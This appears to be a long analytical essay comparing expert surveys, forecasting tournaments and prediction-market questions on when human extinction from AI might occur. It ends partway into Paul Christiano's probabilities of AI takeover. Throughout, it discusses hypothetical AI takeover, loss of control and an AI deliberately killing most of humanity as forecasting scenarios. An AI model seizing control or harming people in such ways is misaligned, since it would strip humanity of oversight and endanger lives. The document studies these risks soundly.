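A survey after the tournament gives more direct evidence because the same people answered questions about human extinction from AI by 2100 and by 2200. The questions assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI had arrived by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. It defined the arrival of transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous annual peak by more than 15%. Hadshar reports the medians for 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts.

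| Assumption and group | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction by 2200 | Risk from 2101 to 2200, given survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070, AI experts | 6% | 7% | 1.1% |
| AGI by 2070, superforecasters | 1% | 3% | 2.0% |
| Transformative AI by 2070, AI experts | 3% | 5% | 2.1% |
| Transformative AI by 2070, superforecasters | 1% | 3% | 2.0% |

The last column is calculated from the other two and wasn't part of the survey. If AGI comes by 2070, the AI experts expect most of the danger to have passed by 2100, while the superforecasters place two thirds of the danger in the following century. In that case, the superforecasters are more worried than the experts about people who reach 2100. Under the other assumption, the two groups are equally worried.

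These are differences between rounded medians, and one or two experts could have moved the experts' median by a percentage point. They also can't replace unconditional forecasts. The superforecasters gave only a 2 to 3% chance that annual growth would pass 15% before 2100, so under the second assumption they were forecasting for a world they thought very unlikely. Still, the survey supports the view that timing explains part of their low figure for this century. Among the superforecasters who answered it, assuming AGI by 2070 raised the estimate for 2100 from 0.225% to 1%.

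### Why the danger might or might not pass

Williams writes that the teams' main disagreements when discussing the extinction year included the time of perils, the danger from technology (especially AI), the likelihood of interstellar travel, and the chance that post-human beings would emerge. She doesn't give the arguments on each side.

Hadshar summarizes the teams' arguments about AI extinction, which bear on the question indirectly. Some forecasters thought that research on AI safety would keep growing and that AI systems would help with it, which would make the danger temporary. Others replied that safety work was falling behind, and that a hostile system might need to succeed only once. If that last point holds for every new generation of systems, the risk accumulates for as long as people build them. Sceptics also argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, because millions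 of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of reaching them. That difficulty would lower the risk of extinction in every century alike, so it can explain why the superforecasters' estimates are low but not why they would fall over time.

Two other forecasts fit the experts' steeper decline. The experts gave a 12.5% chance of a self-sustaining colony beyond Earth by 2100, against the superforecasters' 3%, and settling space is one of the routes out of the time of perils that Thorstad considered. The experts also expected 55% of the world's people to live under autocracy in 2100, against the superforecasters' 65.5%, down from about 71% in 2022. Although the experts were more pessimistic about survival this century, they were more hopeful about some of the conditions that might make later centuries safer. Neither forecast shows that they had those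 conditions in mind when they chose a year.

### What counts as human

The extinction-year question defined humans as biological creatures that meet any of three conditions: they descend from the humans of 2022 through a chain of live births, they could have viable offspring with those humans, or at least half of a panel of 2022 biology professors would consider them members of the genus *Homo*. Under the first condition, descendants who evolved into a new species would still count, so the question avoids the problem that Greaves raised for definitions limited to *Homo sapiens*.

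Digital minds would not count as human, so if humanity gradually and willingly gave way to them in the year 4000, that would count as extinction. Many philosophers would not consider it a catastrophe. The teams' disagreement about post-human beings suggests that some forecasters had such a future in mind. This possibility hardly affects the forecasts for 2100, but it could account for a good part of the later risk. If half of the experts' risk between 2100 and 6261 came from benign replacement, the annual risk of a disastrous extinction would be about 0.008%, a tenth of the rate before 2100. The forecasts could also understate existential risk, because neither question counts a permanent dictatorship or a collapse that leaves survivors.

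The forecasts of future births don't establish how risk changes after 2100. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, another 135 billion people would be born by about 3060, and 500 billion by about 5870. If those dates replaced the median extinction years, the experts' risk would barely fall after 2100 and the superforecasters' would rise. But forecasters may well have expected fewer births in a smaller population, or a growing share of minds that aren't biological. Most of them calculated births from their extinction year and a guess at the birth rate, so the two answers aren't independent.

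Some forecasters instead used the Doomsday Argument, which treats each person as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. In a simple version, it gives a 50% chance that future births will not exceed past births. Past births number somewhat over 100 billion, close to the experts' median. This reasoning relies on the forecaster's place in the order of births, so the estimate carries no information about AI or any other particular danger.

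### Whether any one forecaster holds these views

All of these calculations pair medians from separate questions, so the combination may not match any one expert's view. For example, one hypothetical expert might give a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 and a median extinction year of 1,000,000, a second 6% and 3000, and a third 1% and 6261. Their medians would be 6% and 6261, the same as the tournament experts' medians, which suggest a fivefold fall in annual risk after 2100. But the first expects annual risk to fall almost to zero, the second expects almost no change, and the third expects a slight rise.

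Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, studied 157 individual forecasts from the tournament of extinction by 2100. Five, all from superforecasters, were exactly zero. Among the rest, the annual risk at the 95th percentile was about 68,000 times the risk at the 5th. The total risk by 2100 was about 0.001% at the 5th percentile, 49% at the 95th, and 96% in the highest forecast.

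The Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Karger suggested that a general belief about how fragile the world is might explain this. If so, the same people probably gave early extinction years, and the steep fall in the experts' medians could come from combining some experts who expect danger throughout with others who expect little at any time. Neither Grilo nor Williams matched each person's forecast for 2100 with the extinction year that person gave. The Forecasting Research Institute has published the anonymized data, so a researcher could calculate both annual rates for every forecaster who answered both questions and check whether those most worried about this century expect the sharpest fall.

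## Surveys of AI researchers with and without a deadline

The tournament's figures for AI came from about 30 specialists. Surveys of AI researchers reach thousands of people, and in one of them, respondents in randomly chosen groups answered nearly the same question about catastrophe with or without a hundred-year deadline. If they took the deadline into account, the difference between the groups' answers shows how much risk they expect after those hundred years.

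That survey dates from 2023. In a newer one, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, according to Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. But that preference doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is, or when it would come. People still use the 2023 results for probabilities. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) called the 2023 survey the most recent large expert survey as of early 2026. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used it as the human benchmark for the answers of 241 language models. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, ran another wave in 2024, and in October 2025 she described its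 results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

### Who answered

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working addresses. They offered $50 for taking part, and their invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI wouldn't be especially likely to reply. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it.

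AI Impacts, Grace's research group, gives a good reason to think that the main result wasn't due to worried researchers. Among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 5%, the same as among all respondents.

Many of the estimates came from people who had hardly considered the subject. Only about 10% of respondents called it a particular interest. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey, found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Someone can have a rough sense that AI is dangerous but no view on how much of the danger falls in this century rather than later.

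### The same question with and without a deadline

Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half gave the probability that future AI advances would cause this, with no deadline. A quarter gave the probability that AI advances would cause it within the next 100 years (by 2123). The last quarter gave the probability that it would happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI, also with no deadline. Almost everyone also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of human-level AI.

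| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The same, through failure to control AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The deadline left the median unchanged and lowered the mean by 1.8 percentage points. The two means can be compared directly because respondents were randomly assigned to a version. If respondents took the deadline seriously, the 1.8-point difference estimates the average risk they place after 2123. Based on the standard deviations in the preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the 95% range for the difference is about −0.3 to 3.9 points, so the true difference could be zero.

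Taken literally, these answers describe a sharp time of perils. Later risk given survival is

(16.2 − 14.4) / (100 − 14.4) = 2.1%.

The average annual risk is 0.16% over the first hundred years. If the remaining 2.1% falls in the following thousand years, the average for that period is 0.002% a year, more than seventy times lower. The tournament experts' figures imply only a fivefold drop, although they cover every cause of extinction.

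The survey was large enough to detect a more even split between risk in the first century and risk afterward. Ord's figures suggest that about half of the risk from AI falls after 2120. If the researchers had divided the risk the same way, their mean of 16.2% with no deadline would have implied a mean of about 8% for the first century. Their actual mean for the first century was 14.4%, with a margin of error of less than two points.

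Counting disempowerment as well as extinction probably moves some risk into the first century, because a permanent AI takeover counts at once, even if extinction follows much later. AI Impacts says it isn't clear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their comments.

### Whether respondents noticed the deadline

The researchers may really expect almost all of the danger within a century, which would fit their other forecasts. Their combined forecast gives a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, 76 years before the deadline. Grace and colleagues define this as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent also gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans in all professions within 30 years of reaching this point. Someone who thinks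 the danger comes from the arrival of such systems would put most of it before 2123.

But the same respondents gave a much later date for what sounds like nearly the same achievement. When they were asked about machines that could take over every *occupation*, their forecast reached 50% only in 2116. By that forecast, the technology has only a little better than an even chance of arriving by 2123, so the deadline should exclude close to half of the risk. The estimates showed no such drop, so respondents either had the earlier date in mind or weren't connecting the risk to any date.

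The second explanation is plausible because nobody saw both versions. A person who sees only the version with "within the next 100 years" may read the phrase as "in the foreseeable future" and answer the general question of whether AI is dangerous. The survey's other results show that respondents' sense of time was imprecise. They gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years when Grace and colleagues named probabilities and asked for dates, but within 34 years when the survey named dates and asked for probabilities.

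Some respondents seem to have noticed the deadline. The share giving at least a 10% risk was 47% without it and 41% with it, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about once or twice in a hundred surveys. The median can stay the same despite a shift like this if many people choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%.

A simple calculation shows why the means can't settle the matter. Suppose that a fraction *g* of respondents ignore the deadline and that the rest place a share *s* of all AI risk in the first century. If both kinds of people have the same average estimate for all time, then

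g + (1 − g)s = 14.4/16.2 = 0.89.

The same pair of means fits three different cases, depending on how many respondents ignored the deadline. If none did, respondents put 89% of the risk in the first century. If half did, the other half put 78% there. If four in five did, the remaining fifth put only 44% there and think most of the risk comes later.

People who see both dates are less likely to overlook the difference. The AI experts in the follow-up to the tournament gave answers for both 2100 and 2200, and they put most of the danger before 2100. This favours the view that AI specialists really expect the danger early, but the group was tiny and had spent months on the subject. The survey's public data could allow a larger test, because about 400 people should have answered both the hundred-year version and the question about when high-level machine intelligence will arrive. If they took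 the deadline into account, those who expect it to arrive after 2123 should have given much lower risks than those who expect it soon.

### A narrower event with a higher probability

Failure to control AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. People could also use AI systems they control to build weapons or impose a dictatorship. A catastrophe caused by loss of control therefore can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind, but respondents gave the narrower event a median probability of 10%, compared with 5% for the broader one. The mean was also 3.2 percentage points higher for the narrower event.

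This difference is unlikely to be due to sampling error. The 95% range for the difference in means is about 0.9 to 5.5 percentage points, and the smaller 2022 survey shows the same pattern, with means of 20.5% and 15.7% and medians of 10% and 5%.

Psychologists call this kind of error the conjunction fallacy. A specific story can seem more likely than the general outcome that includes it, because the story is easier to imagine. "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" tells respondents how a catastrophe could happen, which "future AI advances" does not. Some respondents may also have misread the question and given the chance of catastrophe *if* humans lose control, which would be higher.

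The result complicates an inference that AI Impacts draws from the hundred-year version. AI Impacts argues that because Grace and her colleagues assigned the versions at random, a median of 5% within 100 years means that researchers as a whole must put the risk for all time at 5% or more. This reasoning is valid if people's beliefs are consistent. But applied to the control version, it implies a median for all time of 10% or more, while the 1,321 people who answered the all-time question directly gave a median of 5%. AI Impacts' lower bound still holds, but a reader who wants the actual figure has to choose between two answers that differ by a factor of two.

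This matters even more for later risk, which is a difference between two figures. Removing the deadline moved the mean by 1.8 points in the expected direction, but naming a cause moved it by 3.2 points in a direction that can't be right. A wording effect of that size can hide or create a 1.8-point difference. With an error of 3.2 points in either direction, the risk after 2123 could be anything from zero to five percentage points, so the survey doesn't support the claim that researchers expect lasting security.

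### The long-run effect of human-level AI

The fourth question in the table is the closest to a question about what happens after transformative AI arrives. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and asked how good or bad its overall effect on humanity would be "in the long run". Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Because respondents assume the AI will arrive and the question has no end date, the timing of its arrival shouldn't affect their answers.

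Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. One in ten of all respondents put that chance at 25% or higher. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in all three surveys (2016, 2022 and 2023). A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite, used the same five outcomes and found a median of 2%.

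The answers combine the danger of the transition with the danger afterward. If R is the risk during the transition and A is the risk for people who get through it safely, then the long-run risk is

L = R + (1 − R)A.

With L at the mean of 9%, a transition risk (R) of 8% leaves an aftermath risk (A) of 1.1%, while a transition risk of 2% leaves 7.1%. Answers to the survey question are consistent with both, but A can't exceed L because R can't be negative. The average respondent therefore implies at most a 9% risk from AI after a safe transition. Ord's estimate of later risk from all causes is 40%.

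That ceiling is unreliable for two reasons. First, the question is about the overall effect of AI, so a respondent who imagines ten thousand very good years followed by a disaster might well call the effect extremely good. The answers could therefore leave out the late catastrophes that matter here. Second, they leave out any later danger unrelated to AI.

The 9% is also hard to reconcile with the mean of 16.2% on the direct question. It should be the higher of the two, because this question assumes that human-level AI exists, and "extremely bad" covers at least as much as extinction or permanent disempowerment. Catastrophes caused by weaker AI, such as a pathogen that terrorists design with its help, could explain part of the gap, but to explain all of it they would have to make up nearly half of all the risk from AI. The format is a likelier cause, since people who divide 100% among five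 outcomes have to consider the good ones, which people asked only about extinction don't. If 16.2% is nearer to what researchers believe, the ceiling on the aftermath risk rises to 16.2%.

Answers to the two questions also changed differently between 2022 and 2023. The mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for extinction or disempowerment with no deadline rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%. The first result alone could suggest that researchers had become much less worried, and the second that their views had not changed.

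### Earlier polls and the people who come to conferences

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked an earlier version of the long-run question. They surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses from 549 invitations. They asked respondents to assume a less demanding form of high-level machine intelligence, able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% among the same five outcomes. They labelled the worst outcome "existential catastrophe" and did not give human extinction as an example.

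| Group | Responses | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 8% |
| All | 170 | 18% |

The overall figure is twice the 9% that Grace and colleagues found ten years later, but the two surveys sampled different groups, so the gap doesn't mean researchers became less worried. About two thirds of Müller and Bostrom's responses came from people at conferences the two had organized or hosted. The most cited authors and the members of the Greek association, who are closer to the people Grace and colleagues surveyed, gave 8% and 6%, slightly below the 2023 mean.

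People who attend an event about the dangers of AI tend to give higher estimates than AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the no-deadline question to an audience at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60% range and the mean was 50.5%, three times the mean for AI researchers. The paper attributes the gap partly to self-selection and partly to two years of progress in AI and changes in the question, which offered ranges instead of a blank space and added the condition that AI development is unimpeded.

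The same caution applies to an often quoted 2008 poll, taken at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. Participants gave a median probability of 19% for human extinction by 2100 from all causes. That is three times the median of the tournament's experts, but the participants had chosen to spend several days discussing such risks. The poll also covers only the period to 2100, so it can't show how their estimates would change over later centuries.

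The oldest poll, from the early 1970s, had no deadline. The AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists, asking among other things about the risk of an "ultimate 'takeover' of human affairs by intelligent machines". According to his summary, quoted by Müller and Bostrom, about half called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". These words can't be converted into probabilities, but the division of opinion looks similar to the one fifty years later, when 47% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more and the rest put it lower.

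### The century after a safe transition

None of these surveys includes a question about how dangerous the world would be once the transition had gone well. Respondents to such a question would assume that human-level AI has existed for, say, thirty years, that no existential catastrophe has happened, and that people are still in charge. They would then estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause over the next hundred years.

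The existing questions each lack part of this. The hundred-year version starts in 2023, so it mostly covers the transition. The long-run question assumes that the technology exists, but not that it arrived safely. The follow-up to the tournament gives a figure for the twenty-second century by subtraction, but only for extinction caused by AI, and the experts were never asked to imagine what a successful transition would look like. Two people could give the same answers to every question in the 2023 survey and still disagree about the later risk. One might expect a safe outcome because governments agree to strict limits on AI, but worry that the agreement will break down in 2150. The other might expect it because AI systems turn out to be trustworthy, and see almost no danger left by then.

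The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a suitable group of respondents, a standing panel of AI experts who already answer questions that assume specific scenarios for AI progress. A safe transition could be one of those scenarios. The panel's questions on catastrophe count only events that kill more than a tenth of humanity, so a permanent loss of control in which few people die would need a separate question.

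## Prediction platforms on extinction by 2100 and after

Surveys record what people believed at one time, while prediction platforms keep questions open for years and let forecasters change their answers. Metaculus, where people state probabilities, and Manifold, where they trade play money, both have long-running questions about human extinction. A few of these questions extend past 2100, but very few forecasters take part in them.

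### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Anyone can sign up to Metaculus and make forecasts. Forecasters give a probability for a yes-or-no question and a probability distribution over possible dates for a question about a date. Each forecast stands until the forecaster changes or withdraws it. Metaculus publishes the median of the standing forecasts, with more weight on recent ones, as the "Community Prediction". For dates, it also shows the 25th and 75th percentiles.

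Until November 2024 the site also maintained a "Metaculus Prediction", which gave more weight to people with good track records. On questions that resolved in 2021, it was barely more accurate than the Community Prediction, with a Brier score (a measure of squared error, where lower is better) of 0.107 compared with 0.108. But the two methods have given very different results on extinction, where nobody can check the answer.

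### Extinction by 2100

The most active of these questions is jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017). Its Community Prediction was 1% in both October and November 2025, and about 1,700 people had made forecasts by November. The median forecast in the tournament was also 1% among superforecasters, but 6% among experts.

A narrower question on Metaculus, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, covers only AI. In January 2025, when only 44 people had answered, the median forecast was 1.0% but the mean was 19.1%. Half of them gave 1% or less, so if everyone counts equally, the other half must have averaged at least 37%. Eight people at 99.9% and 36 at 1% would produce almost exactly these figures, but so would a more even spread among the higher half. The median doesn't show how high the forecasts above it are. By October 2025, 76 people had answered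 and the median had risen to 2%.

Someone who gives AI a 1% chance of nearly wiping out humanity by 2100 probably also views risk in the twenty-second century differently from someone who gives it a 90% chance. The published median can't show whether they disagree about that later risk.

### When the last human would die

In *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), the one Metaculus question directly about the timing of AI risk, forecasters estimate when the last human would die. In October 2025, the median forecast from 71 people was February 2046, with a range from May 2033 to 2086. An earlier version of the page labels the ends of the range as the lower 25% and upper 75%, so the range covers the middle half of the distribution. Forecasters therefore place about three quarters of the pre-2300 AI extinction risk before 2086, and somewhat more before 2100.

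Each quarter of the risk covers a longer period than the last:

| Period | Share of AI extinction risk before 2300 | Average share per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to May 2033 | 25% | 3.3% |
| May 2033 to February 2046 | 25% | 2.0% |
| February 2046 to 2086 | 25% | 0.6% |
| 2086 to 2300 | 25% | 0.12% |

The yearly share falls by a factor of nearly thirty, which implies a sharp "time of perils", at least for AI. The tournament's AI experts also expected the risk to peak before mid-century.

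But these figures show only *when* AI would cause extinction if it did so before 2300. They don't show how likely that is. Let *p* be the risk from AI by 2100, and *s* the share of the risk before 2300 that falls before 2100. The total risk by 2300 is then *p*/*s*, and

later risk given survival = *p*(1 − *s*) / (*s*(1 − *p*)).

If *s* is 75%, its lowest plausible value here, the 2% median for a near-extinction by 2100 implies a later risk of at most 0.7%, and the mean of 19.1% implies at most 7.9%. Someone who puts the AI risk by 2100 at 50% and accepts the same dates should put the later risk at up to 33%. The same answer to the date question is compatible with all three later risks.

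The calculation combines answers from different people about slightly different events. If a few thousand people survived for decades after an AI catastrophe, the population would fall below 5,000 long before the last human died, so some of the later deaths may result from earlier disasters. The upper end of the range is also unstable. Early in 2025, with 66 forecasters, it was January 2101, which put a quarter of the risk after 2100. Within the year it had become fifteen years earlier, though only five more people had joined.

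### Questions that run past 2100

Manifold has the closest thing to a matched pair. Its users buy and sell shares in yes-or-no outcomes with a play currency called mana, and the price of a YES share serves as the market's probability. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a comparison of forecasts on the two platforms, found the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between 12% and 13% whether the deadline was 2060, 2080, 2100 or 2150. Even if the true figures were 12% by 2100 and 13% by 2150, the risk over those fifty years, given survival, would be only

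(13 − 12) / (100 − 12) = 1.1%.

Taken literally, the prices imply that traders expect almost all of the danger to come before 2060. A simpler explanation is that traders ignore the deadline, as many respondents to the survey of AI researchers may have done. The 2100 price has changed little since. In June 2026, Dillard's *Manifold Creator* page listed it at 14%, with 814 traders. Another user, Nick Allen, created versions for 2200, 2300 and so on up to 3000, but hardly anyone has traded on them.

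Manifold's *ASI when? and What Civilization in year 3000?* combines the arrival date of artificial superintelligence with the state of the world in 3000. Its three "doom" outcomes, in which all human consciousness ends forever, add up to 40%. Combined with the 14% for AI extinction by 2100, this implies a risk of about 30% between 2100 and 3000, given survival to 2100. That is 0.04% a year, about twice the 0.02% implied by the 2100 and 2150 markets and about a fifth of the yearly risk before 2100. The similarity between the two post-2100 rates is probably luck, since thirteen people had traded, eight of the twelve outcomes stood at exactly 3%, and the creator recommended against treating the prices as serious forecasts.

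Metaculus users have also forecast what would follow a collapse that left survivors. Arepo, Grilo and colleagues (2024) recorded a 69% chance, as of March 2024, that the population would exceed a billion again by the year 3000 if it fell below 400 million before 2100. By late 2025, forecasters on a separate Metaculus question gave a 22% chance that such a fall would lead to extinction within twenty years. If both figures are right, 31% of collapses end without a recovery by 3000, including the 22% that end in early extinction. The other 9 percentage points are 12% of the cases in which people survive the first twenty years. The forecasters evidently expected most of the danger to come soon after a collapse. Not all of that 12% is necessarily catastrophic, because a smaller population could still flourish.

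Other questions set their time frame from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead of using a calendar date. In October 2025, the 142 forecasters on will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024) had a median of 2%. The median for AI cutting the population below 5,000 by 2100 was also 2%, which would leave no additional risk for the decades after those five years.

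That is inconsistent with the date question. If AGI arrives in 2032, Metaculus's median forecast in April 2026, the five years end in 2037, and only about a third of the AI extinction risk before 2300 comes before the end of that year. A 2% risk in those five years would then mean a risk of about 6% by 2300 and at least 4.5% by 2100.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

A group of questions called Ragnarök, after the end of the world in Norse myth, breaks catastrophe into steps. Forecasters estimate the chance that the population falls by at least a tenth within five years, the chance that AI would be the cause, and the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people. Combining the October 2025 figures for the first and last steps with a slightly earlier 40% for the cause gives

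0.33 × 0.40 × 0.26 = 3.4%

for an AI catastrophe this century that kills at least 95% of humanity.

*Probability of AI-caused disaster* used the same approach but stopped before the last step, giving a 13.2% probability of an AI catastrophe of any size. Forecasts of whether AI would be the cause varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15% to 75%.

*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* concludes from earlier figures in the Ragnarök series that Metaculus's forecasts contradict each other. At the time, the site gave a 0.3% chance of extinction by 2100. The series implied a 12.16% chance of losing 95% of humanity from any cause based on the Community Predictions, or 3.66% based on the Metaculus Predictions. These two ways of averaging forecasts were equally accurate on ordinary questions, but their estimates here differed by more than a factor of three.

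The charge of contradiction is only partly fair. A 95% fall from today's population would leave about 400 million people, who might recover. Multiplying by the 22% chance that such a collapse ends in extinction reduces the 3.66% to 0.8% and the 12.16% to 2.7%, both still well above 0.3%. The October 2025 figures fit together better, because the 3.4% becomes 0.75%, which is consistent with 1% for extinction from all causes. However, the 22% comes from only 44 people and covers every kind of collapse. A war or pandemic eventually ends, whereas an AI that had deliberately killed 95% of humanity might well go on to kill the rest. If the chance of that were 75% instead of 22%, the 3.4% would become 2.6%, which is above the 1% for all causes.

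Other pairs are harder to reconcile. A 2% chance that AI cuts the population below 5,000 is compatible with a 1% chance of extinction from every cause only if humanity survives to 2100 in at least half of those cases. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* also reports Metaculus forecasts of the *existential* risk from AGI, depending on when it arrives: 50% for an arrival between 2025 and 2030, 29% for the 2030s, 12% for 2040 to 2060, and 8% for 2060 to 2100. If the 1% for extinction is right, at most one in eight of these existential catastrophes could involve extinction by 2100 with the latest arrival, and at most one in 29 with an arrival in the 2030s.

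The inputs also move a great deal. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) put the chance that an AI catastrophe kills at least 95% of people at 45% in December 2024. Ten months later it was 26%. In the comments on Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030*, a user called jack multiplied five Metaculus forecasts to estimate the risk of extinction from AI by 2030:

0.50 × 0.48 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.40 = 3.6%.

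The five numbers are for weak AGI by 2027, superintelligence within three years of it, a bad transition, the loss of 95% of humanity, and extinction after such a loss. The forecast on the direct Metaculus question was 1.4% for the whole period to 2100. Replacing only the last two numbers with the October 2025 values of 26% and 22% lowers jack's estimate to 0.7%, which no longer contradicts the direct forecast, although nobody resolved the original contradiction.

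Forecasts can also seem to contradict each other when a reader drops a condition. Arepo and colleagues list "~48% (!)" as the probability that AGI arrives by 2100 *and* kills more than 95% of humans. They probably copied the Ragnarök forecast that is conditional on an AI catastrophe, since the two numbers are so close.

### Why rewards fail

Prediction markets normally correct such errors because somebody can profit from a wrong price. On extinction, nobody can. A trader who buys YES at 14% collects only if everyone is dead. A trader who buys NO pays 86 mana for a share that returns 100 in 2100, so with *T* years to wait, the annual return at a price of *p* is

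(1/(1 − *p*))^(1/*T*) − 1,

or about 0.2% a year. For someone who can earn 5% a year elsewhere, 100 mana in 2100 is worth less than 3 today. Such a trader would buy NO and hold it only if the market put extinction above 97%. Below that, no one who intends to wait for the outcome has a financial reason to move the price.

Scrooge McDuck, in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, describes both sides of this problem and concludes that the prices behave more like opinion polls. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* calls them "mana-weighted polls", since people with more play money have more influence. Winning traders could still collect after a smaller disaster, so Scrooge McDuck created markets on AI disasters of increasing size, hoping to learn from the prices how steeply the odds fall as disasters get larger. Low participation made some of those prices unreliable too. At one point the price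 for an AI disaster killing at least 10,000 people was 56%, while the price for at least 1,000 was 55%, even though any disaster that meets the first threshold also meets the second.

Metaculus avoids part of the problem because forecasters don't have to tie up any money. In *Less Noise, More Truth*, the company stresses that it isn't a prediction market and that its scores reward people for reporting what they believe. The scores depend on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If she believes the risk is *r* and reports *q*, her expected score is proportional to

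*r* ln *q* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *q*),

which is highest when *q* equals *r*. But extinction removes the first term, because no one will be there to receive the bad score. What remains is highest when *q* is as low as possible, which on Metaculus is 0.1%.

This temptation is weak in practice. Under the rules in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who reports 0.1% instead of 1% gains about one point out of a possible 100, and she must live until 2100 to receive it. A larger problem is that she gains almost nothing by thinking hard about the question. On the date question she gains nothing, because nobody will award points if AI causes extinction, and if it doesn't, Metaculus would presumably annul the question, as it does with other questions whose condition fails.

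Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found a different fault in Metaculus tournaments. Forecasters who wanted one of the few cash prizes had reason to exaggerate their probabilities and keep information to themselves. Metaculus has since changed how it divides the prizes, and it offers none for question series such as Ragnarök. Without prizes, forecasters have less reason to distort their views, but also less reason to take part. About 1,700 people have forecast the probability of extinction by 2100, and 71 have forecast the date of an AI extinction. One persuasive person can sway the estimates of groups this small. A forecaster called Linch, quoted in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, thought a single comment had arguably shifted the community's estimates by about 10%.

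Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, dealt with the problem by telling participants that it would not score their answers to *Will climate change be a cause of human extinction by 2300?*, a question it ran for three months in 2022.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who considers extinction by AI very likely, designed a Manifold market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030. Manifold is due to cancel the market around the start of 2027 and refund the traders. Until then, people who buy YES can sell at a profit if the price rises, so they earn by predicting what others will think, as with reciprocal scoring in the tournament. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reported a price of 13% for this market and 5% for an ordinary market on nearly the same event. The ordinary market's price may be too low because traders can't collect on YES if humanity is extinct. Yudkowsky's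 market may also attract people who share his views, and the two prices alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

In Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign*, a panel of experts in 2100 would estimate how likely survival had been, using a Beta distribution. This distribution describes a belief about a probability with two numbers, here alpha for evidence of survival and beta for evidence of extinction. Its average is alpha divided by their sum. The experts will have seen humanity survive once, so the market subtracts one from their alpha. If they chose 4 and 1, which means an 80% chance of survival, the corrected numbers would be 3 and 1, or 75%. Three people had traded on the market.

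Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* instead relies on a poll of experts in 2100, who would say how much risk from AI people should have assumed in 2023. The market's 17 traders put the answer at 38% for extinction or something worse before 2075, about three times the price of the ordinary markets. One commenter expected enormous hindsight bias, since the experts would know that the danger had passed. Another replied that people have estimated the risk of the Cuban Missile Crisis without that bias. The poll corrects for survival, but traders would still have to wait until 2100 to be paid.

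## Individual forecasters on what follows powerful AI

Platforms and surveys combine answers from different people, so their results may describe a view that nobody holds. One person's estimates avoid this problem if the person explains what each number covers, as Paul Christiano did in 2023. He had led OpenAI's alignment work, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and he later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. He timed his broadest estimates from the arrival of powerful AI, which he defined as AI that makes human labour obsolete.

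### Christiano's first ten years

*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces his list. The last column shows how the figures overlap.

| Event | Probability | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Humans build AI systems that take over | 15% | Part of the 22% |
| The AI that humans build doesn't take over, but it builds smarter AI and a takeover follows some day | 7% | Part of the 22% |
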